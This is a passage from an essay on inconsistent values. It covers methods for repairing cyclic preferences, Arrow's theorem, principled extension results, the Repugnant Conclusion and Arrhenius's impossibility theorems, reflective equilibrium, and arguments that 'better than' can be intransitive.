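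A unique closest ranking becomes rarer as the number of options grows. By niplav's counts, half of the possible preference patterns between two options have one. The share falls to 28% with three options, 16% with four and about 10% with five. The counts give every pattern equal weight, including patterns full of gaps and two-way preferences, so they don't describe real people. But they suggest that a person's values will often have several nearest consistent versions.

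The fourth row matters most to someone who hopes to keep what she cares about. niplav imagines a person whose preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products, but inconsistent across food in general. She would surely want to resolve the conflict without changing her views about fruit. Neither method guarantees this. In one small example, HodgeRank reverses the only comparison that was initially consistent. In niplav's computer tests, the method of fewest changes kept more of the consistent parts on average than HodgeRank did.

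A better method would not remove the problem. niplav proves that if a method must keep every consistent part of someone's preferences in at least one of the rankings it produces, the number of rankings can grow exponentially with the number of options. The proof uses *n* separate three-option cycles, with everything in a higher cycle preferred to everything in a lower one. A largest consistent part contains one preference from each cycle, so there are 3ⁿ of them. Any single ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, and therefore at most 2ⁿ of the parts, so covering them all takes at least (3/2)ⁿ rankings. With ten cycles, or thirty options, she would need at least 58 different rankings to keep every largest consistent part of her preferences.

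The last row is more encouraging. If she prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, the method of fewest changes always keeps that group on top. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank does too, having checked every case with up to five options and random cases with up to thirteen. So if someone ranks every kind of torture below every kind of rudeness, inconsistent preferences among the kinds of rudeness won't overturn that order.

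All this applies only to options whose results are certain. niplav found no satisfactory way to repair inconsistent preferences between gambles, because a structure that could represent all of them was too large to compute with. This is a serious limitation for ethics because people rarely know exactly what their actions will do.

### Revising a ranking

So far every preference in the cycle has had the same standing, but sometimes one of them has authority over the others. A person may have an ordinary ranking and then accept a moral commitment that contradicts part of it. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, study how the rest of her ranking should change. They adapt a set of axioms from the theory of belief revision, which deals with how to absorb new information that contradicts what one believed:

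- The new preference always ends up in the revised ranking.
- If it is compatible with the old preferences, she simply adds it.
- The result is consistent unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Only the content of the preferences matters, and not how she words them.

Two more axioms cover new information that comes in several pieces.

Their example is a streaming service whose records show that a customer prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The customer then reports preferring the comedy to the arthouse film. Three rankings are consistent with the new preference: comedy, arthouse, biopic; biopic, comedy, arthouse; and comedy, biopic, arthouse. The last reverses every comparison in the old ranking, so it seems to change more than necessary. The others reverse two comparisons each, and the axioms don't determine which to choose.

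These two orders agree only that the comedy is above the arthouse film, and the order she wanted to rule out also puts it there. So she can't rule that order out by stating only what the two have in common and leaving the rest open. Haret and Wallner prove that this difficulty is general. Under four mild conditions on how to measure the distance between rankings, no method of moving to the nearest rankings can always express its result as a single set of preferences.

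To get one answer every time, she also needs to rank her own comparisons. Suppose she holds "arthouse over biopic" more firmly than "biopic over comedy". She starts with the new preference and whatever in the old ranking doesn't conflict with it. Then she goes through her old comparisons from the firmest to the weakest, adding each one unless it would complete a cycle. She adds "arthouse over biopic", skips "biopic over comedy", and gets the ranking comedy, arthouse, biopic. Haret and Wallner show that any method that meets a suitable set of axioms and always returns one complete ranking behaves as if it followed a procedure like this.

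They connect the idea with Amartya Sen's suggestion that people should resolve conflicts between preferences by consulting their preferences about those preferences. The idea is also close to Armstrong's proposal for deciding which of someone's wants are mistakes, and it helps in real cases because people often know which of their convictions they would give up last. But the theorem assumes that the ranking of comparisons is strict and complete. Someone whose second-level ranking has ties, gaps or cycles faces the original problem again at that level. This may well be true of the mother, if she is as unwilling to give up her impartiality as her love for her own children.

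### Combining several rankings

One might look for a rule that never produces a cycle, rather than repair a cycle after it appears. Majority rule produced the shopper's cycle, so perhaps she only needs a better rule.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that there are limits to what any such rule can achieve. He was thinking of voters, but the proof works equally well if we replace them with one person's criteria or values. Suppose there are at least three options, and she wants a rule with these properties:

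- Whatever the rankings on the separate criteria, the rule combines them into an ordering.
- If an option is better on every criterion, she prefers it.
- Her ranking of any two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always prevails over the others.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule has all four. The heart of the proof is another cycle. Suppose that whenever taste and price agree, she follows them, whatever keeping suggests. (A similar argument shows that if she doesn't, keeping already prevails on its own.) Now take these rankings:

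- Taste: apples, oranges, pears
- Price: pears, apples, oranges
- Keeping: oranges, pears, apples

Apples are better than oranges on both taste and price, so she prefers apples to oranges. If she also prefers apples to pears, she is following taste alone, against both of the other criteria. If she doesn't, she considers pears at least as good as apples, and therefore prefers pears to oranges, following price alone against the other two. Either way, one criterion determines her preference on some pair against the other two. By the third property, it does so whenever the criteria rank that pair in the same way, and a further step extends this result to every other pair.

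A dictator sounds worse in politics than in one person's ethics. Someone who always puts justice first and considers kindness only to break ties satisfies the other three conditions, and many moral philosophers have defended such priorities. But people who care about several values usually don't want one of them to take priority every time. They would rather let a large gain in kindness outweigh a trivial injustice.

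People can construct consistent values if they have more than rankings to work with. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to someone who scores each option on each criterion and adds up the scores, because she uses the size of the differences as well as their direction. She still has to choose the weights, though, and she is often torn about how to weigh justice against kindness. The theorem also doesn't show how often a rule for combining rankings fails, and if her values mostly agree, she may go for years without meeting a case where hers does.

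Another way out is to drop the third property, as both repair methods in effect do. In the worked example, the person preferred pears to apples. With only those two fruits, both methods would rank pears first. When oranges are added, both rank apples first, though nothing about apples or pears has changed. One can defend this by saying that her comparisons with oranges are further evidence of how much she likes apples. That defence is reasonable for fruit, but it is less comfortable to tell a patient that he lost his place in the queue because of how the committee feels about a third patient in another hospital.

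### Orderings that must respect a principle

Szpilrajn and Suzumura showed when a person can fill the gaps in her preferences, but they let her fill each gap however she likes. Many moral principles restrict this choice by requiring her to rank certain cases alike. Caradonna and Chambers study this kind of requirement in a general form and find that a principle can either force a ranking or make one impossible.

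Suppose someone prefers an apple in any given year to a pear one year later, and also to a pear one year earlier. She has never compared an apple and a pear in the same year. She also accepts the principle that moving both options by a year should not change which she prefers. One might think that she is free to fill the gap as she pleases, but she isn't. If this year's pear were at least as good as this year's apple, then the principle would make next year's pear at least as good as next year's apple, and she would have a cycle:

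pear now ≿ apple now ≻ pear next year ≿ apple next year ≻ pear now

So she has to prefer the apple, although neither transitivity nor the principle would have settled the matter alone. This helps anyone who wants to construct values, because a few judgements and a principle can yield answers to new questions.

With other principles, there may be no consistent way to fill in missing preferences. Consider endless sequences of fruit, one for each year, and the principle that putting the same fruit in front of two sequences doesn't change their ranking. Suppose someone prefers an apple followed by pears for ever to an orange followed by plums for ever. She also prefers an orange and then pears to an apple and then plums. If plums for ever were at least as good as pears for ever, these preferences would form a cycle, so she must rank pears for ever higher. But suppose she also prefers a banana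 and then plums to a cherry and then pears, and a cherry and then plums to a banana and then pears. By the same reasoning, she must rank plums for ever higher. Her four preferences contain no cycle, and she has never compared pears for ever with plums for ever, but no ordering that includes those four preferences and ranks these two sequences can respect the principle.

Caradonna and Chambers trace the difference to whether the order of the changes matters. It does not matter for dates, since moving a date by one year and then by two has the same result as moving it by two and then by one. They prove that for changes of this sort, preferences that already respect the principle and contain no forbidden chain always have an extension that respects it. Such an extension is not guaranteed when the order matters. For example, putting an apple and then an orange in front of a sequence gives a different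 result from putting an orange and then an apple there.

The drowning-child case is a simpler example of a principle that prevents a consistent ranking. The judgements about the two children don't form a cycle, and someone who holds them could rank all the options consistently if she didn't also believe the cases are morally alike.

A principle can even conflict with unanimity among a person's own values. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) examine rules for combining rankings when some options are protected, meaning that certain others may be ranked above them only if every ranking agrees. Suppose a woman has made a promise and will prefer breaking it to keeping it only if kindness and fairness both favour breaking it. Of her four possible plans for Saturday, K1 and K2 keep the promise, and B1 and B2 break it.

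- Kindness: B1, K1, B2, K2
- Fairness: B2, K2, B1, K1

Both values favour B1 over K1 and B2 over K2, so she prefers B1 to K1 and B2 to K2. But kindness favours K1 over B2, and fairness favours K2 over B1, so her rule protects the promise in those two comparisons. This gives B1 ≻ K1 ≿ B2 ≻ K2 ≿ B1, which no ordering can contain, even though each value has a consistent ranking and her rule about promises seems sensible. Curello and Sinander work out exactly which patterns of protection allow an acceptable rule. Their conditions are strict, but they find some natural constraints that satisfy them.

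Finally, some orderings exist but nobody can use them. One example comes from comparing policies by the welfare of every generation in an endless future. Two modest principles seem hard to reject. The first is that one policy is better than another if it is better for some generation and worse for none. The second is that two policies are equally good if they differ only in that two generations have swapped welfare levels, because it doesn't matter which generation comes first.

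These principles don't conflict, but they leave many pairs of futures unranked. For example, they don't rank a future in which odd-numbered generations flourish and even-numbered ones suffer against the reverse, because no finite number of swaps turns one into the other. In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson used an extension theorem like Szpilrajn's to prove that there is an ordering that ranks every pair and respects both principles. This seems to support the view that consistent values can always be constructed.

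But the proof uses the axiom of choice, so it doesn't show how to find the ordering. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed, in different ways, that nobody can explicitly describe such an ordering. Lauwers proved that anyone who had one could derive from it a "non-Ramsey set", a mathematical object whose existence can't be proved without some form of the axiom of choice. A planner can still apply the two principles wherever they settle the comparison. For the remaining pairs, she can know that a fair and complete ranking exists but may never learn which of the two policies it ranks higher.

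## The view that some values must be given up

A planner who compares only finite populations avoids the difficulties of an endless future, because she can list everyone who would live under each policy and how well their lives would go. Yet some of the judgements that people hold most firmly about such comparisons contradict each other. These judgements already cover the cases in question, so she can't resolve the contradiction by adding more. Many philosophers conclude that she has to give one of them up, and that any theory she adopts can only change which one.

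### The Repugnant Conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known conflict of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He found a strong argument that, for any world full of very happy people, a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) gives a shorter argument for the conclusion, which he thinks is true, though he considers its name cruel.

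Suppose we can give each life a number for how well it goes. Zero is the level at which a person has no reason to care whether her life continues, and any life above zero is worth living. Huemer compares worlds only by the welfare of the people in them and leaves aside justice, knowledge and other values. He has three premises:

- Benign Addition: if we make everyone in a world better off and also add new people whose lives are worth living, the result is a better world.
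- Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: if two worlds have the same population, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
- Transitivity: "better than" is transitive when we compare worlds.

Start with a small world of 100 people, all at welfare 99. Raise them to 100 and add a million people at welfare 1. By Benign Addition, this mixed world is better than the small one. Now put everyone at 2. The original hundred lose almost everything, but the total and the average both nearly double, and everyone is equally well off. By Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, this crowded world is better than the mixed one. (Carlsmith uses these numbers too, with lizards as the newcomers, though he misprints the mixed world's total.)

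| World | Who lives there | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 people at 99 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Mixed | 100 people at 100 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,010,000 | about 1.01 |
| Crowded | 1,000,100 people at 2 | 2,000,200 | 2 |

By transitivity, the crowded world is better than the small one. Most people think the opposite, and if we add their judgement to the other two, we get a cycle:

crowded ≻ mixed ≻ small ≻ crowded

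This is a chain of the kind that Suzumura's theorem forbids, so no ordering can contain all three comparisons.

A million newcomers are far more than the argument needs. If we start with *n* people at level *w*, raise each of them by 1 and add *m* people at level 1, then putting everyone at 2 increases the total whenever

2(*n* + *m*) > *n*(*w* + 1) + *m*, which simplifies to *m* > *n*(*w* − 1).

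If the small world has 100 people at level 99, any number of newcomers above 9,800 is enough. However happy the people in the small world are, some finite number of newcomers is enough, and by choosing levels lower than 1 and 2 we can bring welfare in the final world as close to zero as we like.

Parfit's original argument added new people without changing anyone else's welfare, and some philosophers doubt that this improves anything. Huemer avoids this dispute by giving the original people a small gain. Everyone who exists in both worlds gains a point, so the change is an improvement even if we count only them. The newcomers, if we count them too, would rather live at a welfare level of 1 than not live at all. Huemer also objects to Jan Narveson that if we counted only the people who exist in both worlds, it would be an improvement to create ten billion people in constant agony as long as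 this slightly benefited everyone already alive.

Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is hard to deny because higher total welfare and higher average welfare both look like improvements, so the principle could fail only if equality made things worse. As *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* argues, the problem arises for anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that welfare matters at least when everything else is equal.

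### Four ways out

Someone who finds the argument valid has four options:

- She can deny Benign Addition, as people do who rank worlds by average welfare.
- She can deny Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, as Parfit did when he gave special importance to the best things in life.
- She can deny transitivity, as Larry Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels do, at the cost of letting "better than" run in a circle.
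- She can accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Huemer and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö do.

The Crooked Timber blog post *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) defends average welfare with the example of a family deciding whether to have another child. In its view, the family should not have the child if everyone would be better off without it than anyone would be with it, and it makes no sense to give weight to a child who doesn't exist. This is reasonable advice for that family, but in Benign Addition the existing people gain from the newcomers. Someone who cares only about the average must advise the hundred people at 99 to refuse a better life, because the average would fall to about 1.

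She also has to accept what population ethicists call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a hundred people live at 100, and we must add either one person at −10 or a hundred people at 5. Adding the miserable person would lower the average to about 98.9, while adding the hundred mildly happy people would lower it to 52.5, so she should add the miserable person. Parfit also objected that if the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

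The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson deny Benign Addition in another way. They hold that adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level, which they set above zero. Suppose the level is 10. A life at 2 then counts as −8, so the crowded world is worse than the small one. But a life of torment at −100 counts as −110, so adding a million such lives is better than adding 14 million lives at 2. Huemer finds this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people would agree.

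Other theories compromise by ranking small populations roughly by total welfare and large ones roughly by average welfare. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, under a fairly mild assumption, a broad class of such theories can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by implying the Sadistic Conclusion.

Parfit's own proposal, perfectionism, blocks the step from the mixed world to the crowded one. He thought that a change could be for the worse if it destroyed one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even if it brought great benefits overall. This implies that letting a few people hear Mozart might be more important than feeding and housing millions, and Parfit admitted that his view sometimes struck him as crazy. Perfectionism also needs a sharp break somewhere between the best things and lesser ones. Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, others are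 only slightly inferior to Haydn, and Huemer continues the series down to Enya. It is hard to see why any one step should be a loss that nothing further down the series could make up for.

Those who accept the Repugnant Conclusion have to explain why it seems so wrong. Huemer suggests that when people compare the two worlds, they imagine living in each, and they would rather live at 99 than at 2. They also can't picture a billion people any more vividly than a million, and they are bad at adding up small amounts. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but Huemer expects most people to guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, they may mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one. Tännsjö goes further and suggests that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only just worth living.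 If he is right, people in the crowded world would be about as well off as they are.

These explanations weaken the intuition but don't remove it. Someone can imagine that she will live in neither world and still prefer the small one. If people can't grasp large numbers, that is also a reason to be careful with the premises. Benign Addition seems obvious when we imagine adding a few contented people, but less obvious when the added people outnumber everyone else by ten thousand to one.

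### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Perhaps someone will invent a theory with none of these costs. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems to show that nobody can. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, noted that most earlier arguments relied on some version of the controversial principle that adding happy people never makes a world worse. He wanted conditions that were harder to reject. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses these five:

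- Egalitarian Dominance: of two populations of the same size, one is better if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: if enough people would have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living, this matters at least as much as a slight gain for one other person, however badly off she is.
- Non-Elitism: it is at least as good to lower one person's welfare slightly if this brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
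- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of suffering people whom it is never better to add than people with lives worth living, however many of the latter there are.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population we start with, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five. He assumes that the ranking is transitive, but his proof holds even if some populations cannot be compared.

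The proof links many small exchanges. For example, Arrhenius applies Non-Elitism repeatedly to show that any number of people may drop to a lower welfare level, as long as enough worse-off people rise to that level. Each step seems fair on its own, just as each extra grain of sugar seems harmless to the coffee drinker.

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to escape this theorem, because Weak Quality Addition allows that conclusion and rules out a worse one, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, one population might have 100 people at welfare level 100, and another might have 1,000 people in torment at −100 and 60,000 people at 2. The totals are 10,000 and 20,000, so anyone who ranks worlds by total welfare must prefer the second. Arrhenius points out that someone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness could accept the Repugnant Conclusion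 and reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer can't easily do so, since he thinks his argument supports ranking worlds by total welfare.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in this one. Someone who thinks the best lives belong to a different class from mediocre ones might still avoid the conclusion by rejecting Arrhenius's assumption that a finite number of slight losses can turn a wonderful life into a terrible one. But she would have to say where the break comes in a series of lives that each contain one more second of mild pain than the last. In a 2021 forum post, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, elliottthornley tries to rule out this response by adding principles about risk.

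Simon Knutsson disputes the usual view that every theory in population ethics is unsatisfactory. He thinks people disagree about this because they have different intuitions, for example about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Someone who thinks it can't has no reason to accept General Non-Extreme Priority when the one other person is in agony, so she gives up nothing by denying it. The theorem proves that the five judgements are inconsistent, but it can't prove that everyone holds all of them.

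Many people do find all five convincing. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2020) says that results like this appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. This is a stronger challenge than the problem of the three claims about the drowning child, where a person might still hope to find some difference between the cases. Arrhenius has tried to rule out such discoveries in advance in population ethics.

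### From better worlds to right actions

In *The Paradoxes of Future Generations and Normative Theory* (2004), Arrhenius considers whether the problem would disappear if we stopped ranking worlds and asked only what people ought to do. He gives versions of the problem in those terms, and they don't rely on "better than" being transitive.

Huemer's three worlds can illustrate this sort of argument. We replace the claim that the mixed world is better than the small one with the claim that it is wrong to choose the small world when the mixed one is available, and we do the same with the other two comparisons. Suppose the planner can bring about any of the three worlds. She may not choose the small world, because the mixed one is available. She may not choose the mixed world, because the crowded one is available, and she may not choose the crowded world, because the small one is, so whatever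 she does is wrong.

We never inferred one comparison from two others, so she can't object to transitivity. She has to reject one of the three prohibitions or accept that people sometimes have no permissible choice. She might say that the prohibitions apply only when there are two options. Perhaps the mixed world makes it wrong to choose the small one only if choosing the mixed world would be permissible. This is coherent, but it means that whether she may choose the small world can depend on whether the crowded one is available, even if she doesn't intend to choose the crowded one.

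Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, also looks for a theory that fits people's intuitions about their duties to later generations, and ends with a proof that no theory meets all his conditions. Cato, Harada and Oshitani use two impossibility results of their own to argue that the problem also affects deontologists, who deny that we must always produce the most welfare and so may think they avoid it.

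### How much should the Repugnant Conclusion count?

In 2021, the journal *Utilitas* published a joint statement by 29 researchers, most of them philosophers and economists. They included Tännsjö, Broome and Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who proved an early version of the paradox. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three claims:

- A theory of population ethics may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
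- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may decide whether we should accept it.

They did not claim that the Repugnant Conclusion is true or that avoiding it has no value. They also had different reasons. Some trusted the arguments for the conclusion more than the intuition against it. Others doubted that "a life barely worth living" has a clear enough meaning, or thought that no government will ever have to choose between the populations the conclusion compares.

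Another argument in the statement is that theories designed to avoid the conclusion also have repugnant results when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a million people live at zero. If we add 100 people at 100, the average rises to about 0.01, but if we add a million people at 1, it rises to 0.5. Someone who cares only about the average should therefore add the million barely happy people, which conflicts with the same intuition that led her to reject total welfare.

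Zuber and colleagues also quote Parfit, who wrote late in his life that he had been wrong to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions were implausible. They admit that Parfit might never have agreed with their three claims.

The most direct criticism came in an online discussion among effective altruists, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for …* (2021). One participant agreed with every claim in the statement but thought that philosophers should argue with each other rather than circulate what was almost a petition. Another thought it contained so little argument that it amounted to social pressure. Others wondered whether thirty equally distinguished people might sign an opposing statement, and what population ethicists were supposed to work on instead. Defenders answered that the field had spent decades looking for ways around the conclusion, and that a summary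 of neglected arguments was useful. The economist Dean Spears, one of the 29, replied that the statement took a substantive position and that researchers in other fields often publish joint statements.

The critics are right that the signatures prove little, but the first claim doesn't depend on them. If every available theory has some implication that most people find incredible, having one isn't enough to disqualify a theory. The 29 authors left open how heavily the Repugnant Conclusion should count against a theory. In May 2021, while discussing his own impossibility result, elliottthornley accepted Spears's request to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears remarked that a satisfactory theory becomes possible once we drop that requirement.

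### Deciding what to revise

Philosophers usually settle such conflicts by a procedure that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem right to her. When she finds a conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. She then checks for new conflicts and continues until her principles and judgements fit together. For example, she might begin by ranking worlds by average welfare, notice that on this view she ought to prefer adding a miserable person to adding a hundred happy ones, and switch to total welfare, which she has to reconsider when she learns about the crowded world.

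The procedure leaves her to decide how sure she is of each judgement. Huemer proposes five questions to help decide whether to revise an intuition:

1. Does it conflict with other intuitions that are firm and widely shared?
2. Can we explain how a bias or a mistake might have produced it?
3. Is there more than one independent argument against it?
4. Does it lack support from other intuitions and from a satisfactory theory?
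5. Is there a natural theory that explains why the opposite would be true?

Each "yes" is a reason to revise the intuition, though none is decisive. Huemer answers "yes" to all five questions about the judgement that the small world is better than the crowded one.

He also gives an example of how people's judgements about creating lives conflict. Jon and Mary have two children and are thinking about a third, who would have a good life but make the parents slightly worse off. A friend says that it would be better not to have the child. They have Sally anyway. Twenty years later, over dinner with the whole family, the friend says that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people would think the advice reasonable and the dinner remark outrageous. Yet the remark seems to be the same advice in the past tense, so it is hard to see how only one of them could be true. Huemer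 attributes this difference in judgement to a bias in favour of people who actually exist. Alternatively, the remark may be true but cruel, or the advice may have been about what suited Jon and Mary rather than what was better overall.

Two people can follow this procedure correctly and reach different results. Huemer's three premises and the judgement in favour of the small world are four claims, any three of which are consistent. A person following the procedure drops the claim she is least sure of. Someone who is least sure of Benign Addition may end up with a critical level, while someone who is least sure of the judgement about the small world will agree with Huemer. A person who is equally sure of all four can't use the method to decide which to drop, just as the shopper whose preferences were equally strong couldn't use the repair methods to decide which preference to change.

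People also differ over what the procedure should take into account. Huemer's fifth question favours simple theories, and a person who doubts that morality is simple will give it less weight. Zuber and colleagues mention the view that practical cases should count for more than cases that could never arise. On this view, a planner might choose a theory because its implications for pensions and family policy are sensible, without ever considering the Repugnant Conclusion. The order in which she meets the cases could also matter. If she first hears about the Sadistic Conclusion after years of defending the average view, she may tolerate it more easily than a newcomer would.

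### What it means to give up a value

Suppose the planner decides that the crowded world is better. She may conclude, as Huemer does, that her old judgement was false, like a guess that the folded paper would be a hundred feet thick. If so, she has lost nothing of value by changing her mind and has no reason for regret.

She may instead believe that excellent lives have a special importance, but that she gave it too much weight. She drops the verdict that the small world is better and keeps the value that led her to it. This is less drastic, and it can make her consistent, because the cycle consists of overall verdicts. But Huemer's premises have no exceptions, and together they favour the crowded world whenever its total welfare is even slightly higher. So if she wants a few excellent lives to outweigh many mediocre ones in some cases, she must also weaken a premise, perhaps by treating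 Benign Addition as only usually true.

Acting against a value with regret is different again. The mother on the hospital committee may give the bed to the sicker child, believe that she was right, and still grieve that she failed to protect her own child. She is not being inconsistent, because she has a single judgment about what to do and still cares about the value she acted against. Similarly, a doctor with one bed and two patients can be sorry for the patient she turned away without thinking that she chose wrongly.

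But the mother may also believe that she did wrong, and that she would have done wrong by giving the bed to her own child. Regret doesn't resolve this conflict, because she still believes both things. She is in the same position as the planner who is not permitted to choose any of the three worlds. The only belief she has given up is that there is always something right to do.

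## The view that inconsistent values may be kept

So far the planner has tried to get rid of her cycle. She could instead keep it and go on thinking that the crowded world is better than the mixed one, the mixed one better than the small one, and the small one better than the crowded one.

Philosophers have defended such inconsistency in three ways, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. Some hold that "better than" itself can form a cycle, in which case the planner's three judgements could all be true. Others argue only that a reasonable person can have preferences that form a cycle, and make no claim about which worlds are better. The third defence is that two duties can conflict while both remain binding.

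### "Better than" in a circle

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin based their case on spectrum arguments, in which each change in a series makes things worse, yet the final outcome is better than the first. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes an example from Rachels (1998) about one person's pain.

| Outcome | Length | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Excruciating agony |
| B | 100 years | Slightly less intense than in A |
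| C | 10,000 years | Slightly less intense than in B |
| D | 1 million years | Slightly less intense than in C |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 10⁴⁸ years | Mild |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ years | Slightly less intense than in Y |

B seems worse than A, because a hundred times as many years of pain more than make up for a slight drop in intensity. For the same reason C seems worse than B, and so on down to Z. But Z is only a mild pain, and Rachels thinks that even 10⁵⁰ years of it would be better than a year of agony. That gives a cycle of 26 outcomes:

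A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ … ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ A

Suppose the agony in A counts as 100 units of pain a year, and the intensity falls by equal steps to 1 unit a year in Z. Multiplying intensity by length gives a total of 100 units for A, 9,604 for B and 10⁵⁰ for Z, and every step makes the total at least twenty times larger. Someone who simply adds up pain therefore thinks Z is by far the worst outcome, so she has no cycle. The cycle arises because most people agree with her about each step but refuse to add when they compare A with Z.

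In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes asking his audiences two questions. Would they rather have a certain pain, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long? And in a very long life, would they rather have fifteen mosquito bites a month plus two years of torture, or sixteen bites a month and no torture? He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter pain and the extra mosquito bite. The estimate rests only on his impressions from lectures, but it is easy to agree with both answers. A series of small steps, each to a slightly milder but longer pain, leads from the torture to the extra bite. Anyone who prefers the shorter pain at every step, but also prefers the extra bite to the torture, therefore has cyclic preferences.

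Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected in 2003 that the steps might never reach the mild pain. If each pain is only slightly milder than the last, the reductions could keep shrinking. An intensity that starts at 100 and moves halfway towards 10 each time goes to 55, 32.5 and 21.25, and never reaches 10. The philosopher Zeno argued in a similar way that Achilles could never catch a tortoise. Carlson answers by fixing the size of the reduction in advance. If there is some small reduction in intensity that never makes up for a much longer pain, a finite number of steps of that size reaches the mild pain. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain. He doesn't claim that the repaired argument is sound.

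Temkin explains the cycle by distinguishing two views of how good an outcome is. On the Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on what is in it. We could in principle give each outcome a numerical score, so "better than" would have to be transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, what matters about an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. When we compare A with B, the two pains do similar damage to a life, so length determines which is better. When we compare A with Z, one pain ruins a life for a year and the other never does, so length hardly matters. If different factors are relevant in different comparisons, there is no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive. Rachels relies on a related principle, that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

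If Temkin's second view is right, some ordinary reasoning is unreliable. Someone choosing among seven cars can compare two, discard the worse one, compare the better one with the next car, and finish after six comparisons. But if the first car can be better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, she may have discarded a car that is better than her final choice.

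Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that transitivity and the two common judgements about pain can't all be true, and compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several precious balls but keeps reaching out to save whichever is falling. This position is too weak for the defence, because the planner can keep all her values only if she gives up transitivity for good.

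### Whether the spectrum is a mistake

According to Temkin, Broome thinks that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". On this view, someone who says that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A is misusing the word, much as she would misuse "taller" if she said the same about three people's heights. Temkin grants that people may use "better" this way. But there is another sense, in which A is better than B if there is most reason to rank A higher, given everything that matters for comparing those two. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are like, not on how we define "better".

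Temkin seems right about this. Even if Broome is right about the word, his reply leaves most of the problem unsolved. It would follow that one of the judgements about pain is false, but we can't work out from a fact about English whether the false one is the judgement about torture and mosquito bites or a judgement about one of the small steps.

A different reply tries to explain how people go wrong. In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore describe a shortcut that people use when options differ in more than one respect. If two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the first respect and choose by the second. This saves effort but easily produces cycles. Suppose an employer scores three applicants as follows.

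| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer treats a difference of one point as no difference, and goes by intelligence when the applicants differ clearly in both intelligence and experience. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so he prefers X, who has more experience. He prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ clearly in both, so he prefers Z, who is more intelligent. His preferences form a cycle because he ignores a one-point difference in intelligence twice, but counts the two-point difference between X and Z.

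This diagnosis fits the applicants better than it fits Rachels's example, to which Voorhoeve and Binmore don't apply it. If it did apply, people would be ignoring the slight drop in intensity from A to B, and from B to C, and noticing the total drop only when they reach Z. But a person can attend carefully to the drop between A and B and still think that 99 more years of near-agony outweigh it. Someone who multiplied intensity by duration would agree with her about every step. If there is a mistake in the spectrum, it could just as well be the refusal to add up the pain when comparing A with Z.

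Or the trouble may be vagueness, as in the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, which nobody takes to show that logic has failed. Somewhere between A and Z there may be a step at which the longer pain is no worse, because the pain has stopped ruining the person's life. We can't find that step because "ruining" is vague. *Intransitive Ethics* denies that these are merely arguments about heaps, and holds that any ethical theory complex enough to be plausible will generate cycles. The two cases do differ, since removing one grain plainly matters very little, whereas a defender of transitivity has to say that at some point in the series, a hundred times as many years of almost the same pain would be no worse. That is possible, but much harder to believe than that removing some grain turns a heap into a non-heap.

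### The self-torturer

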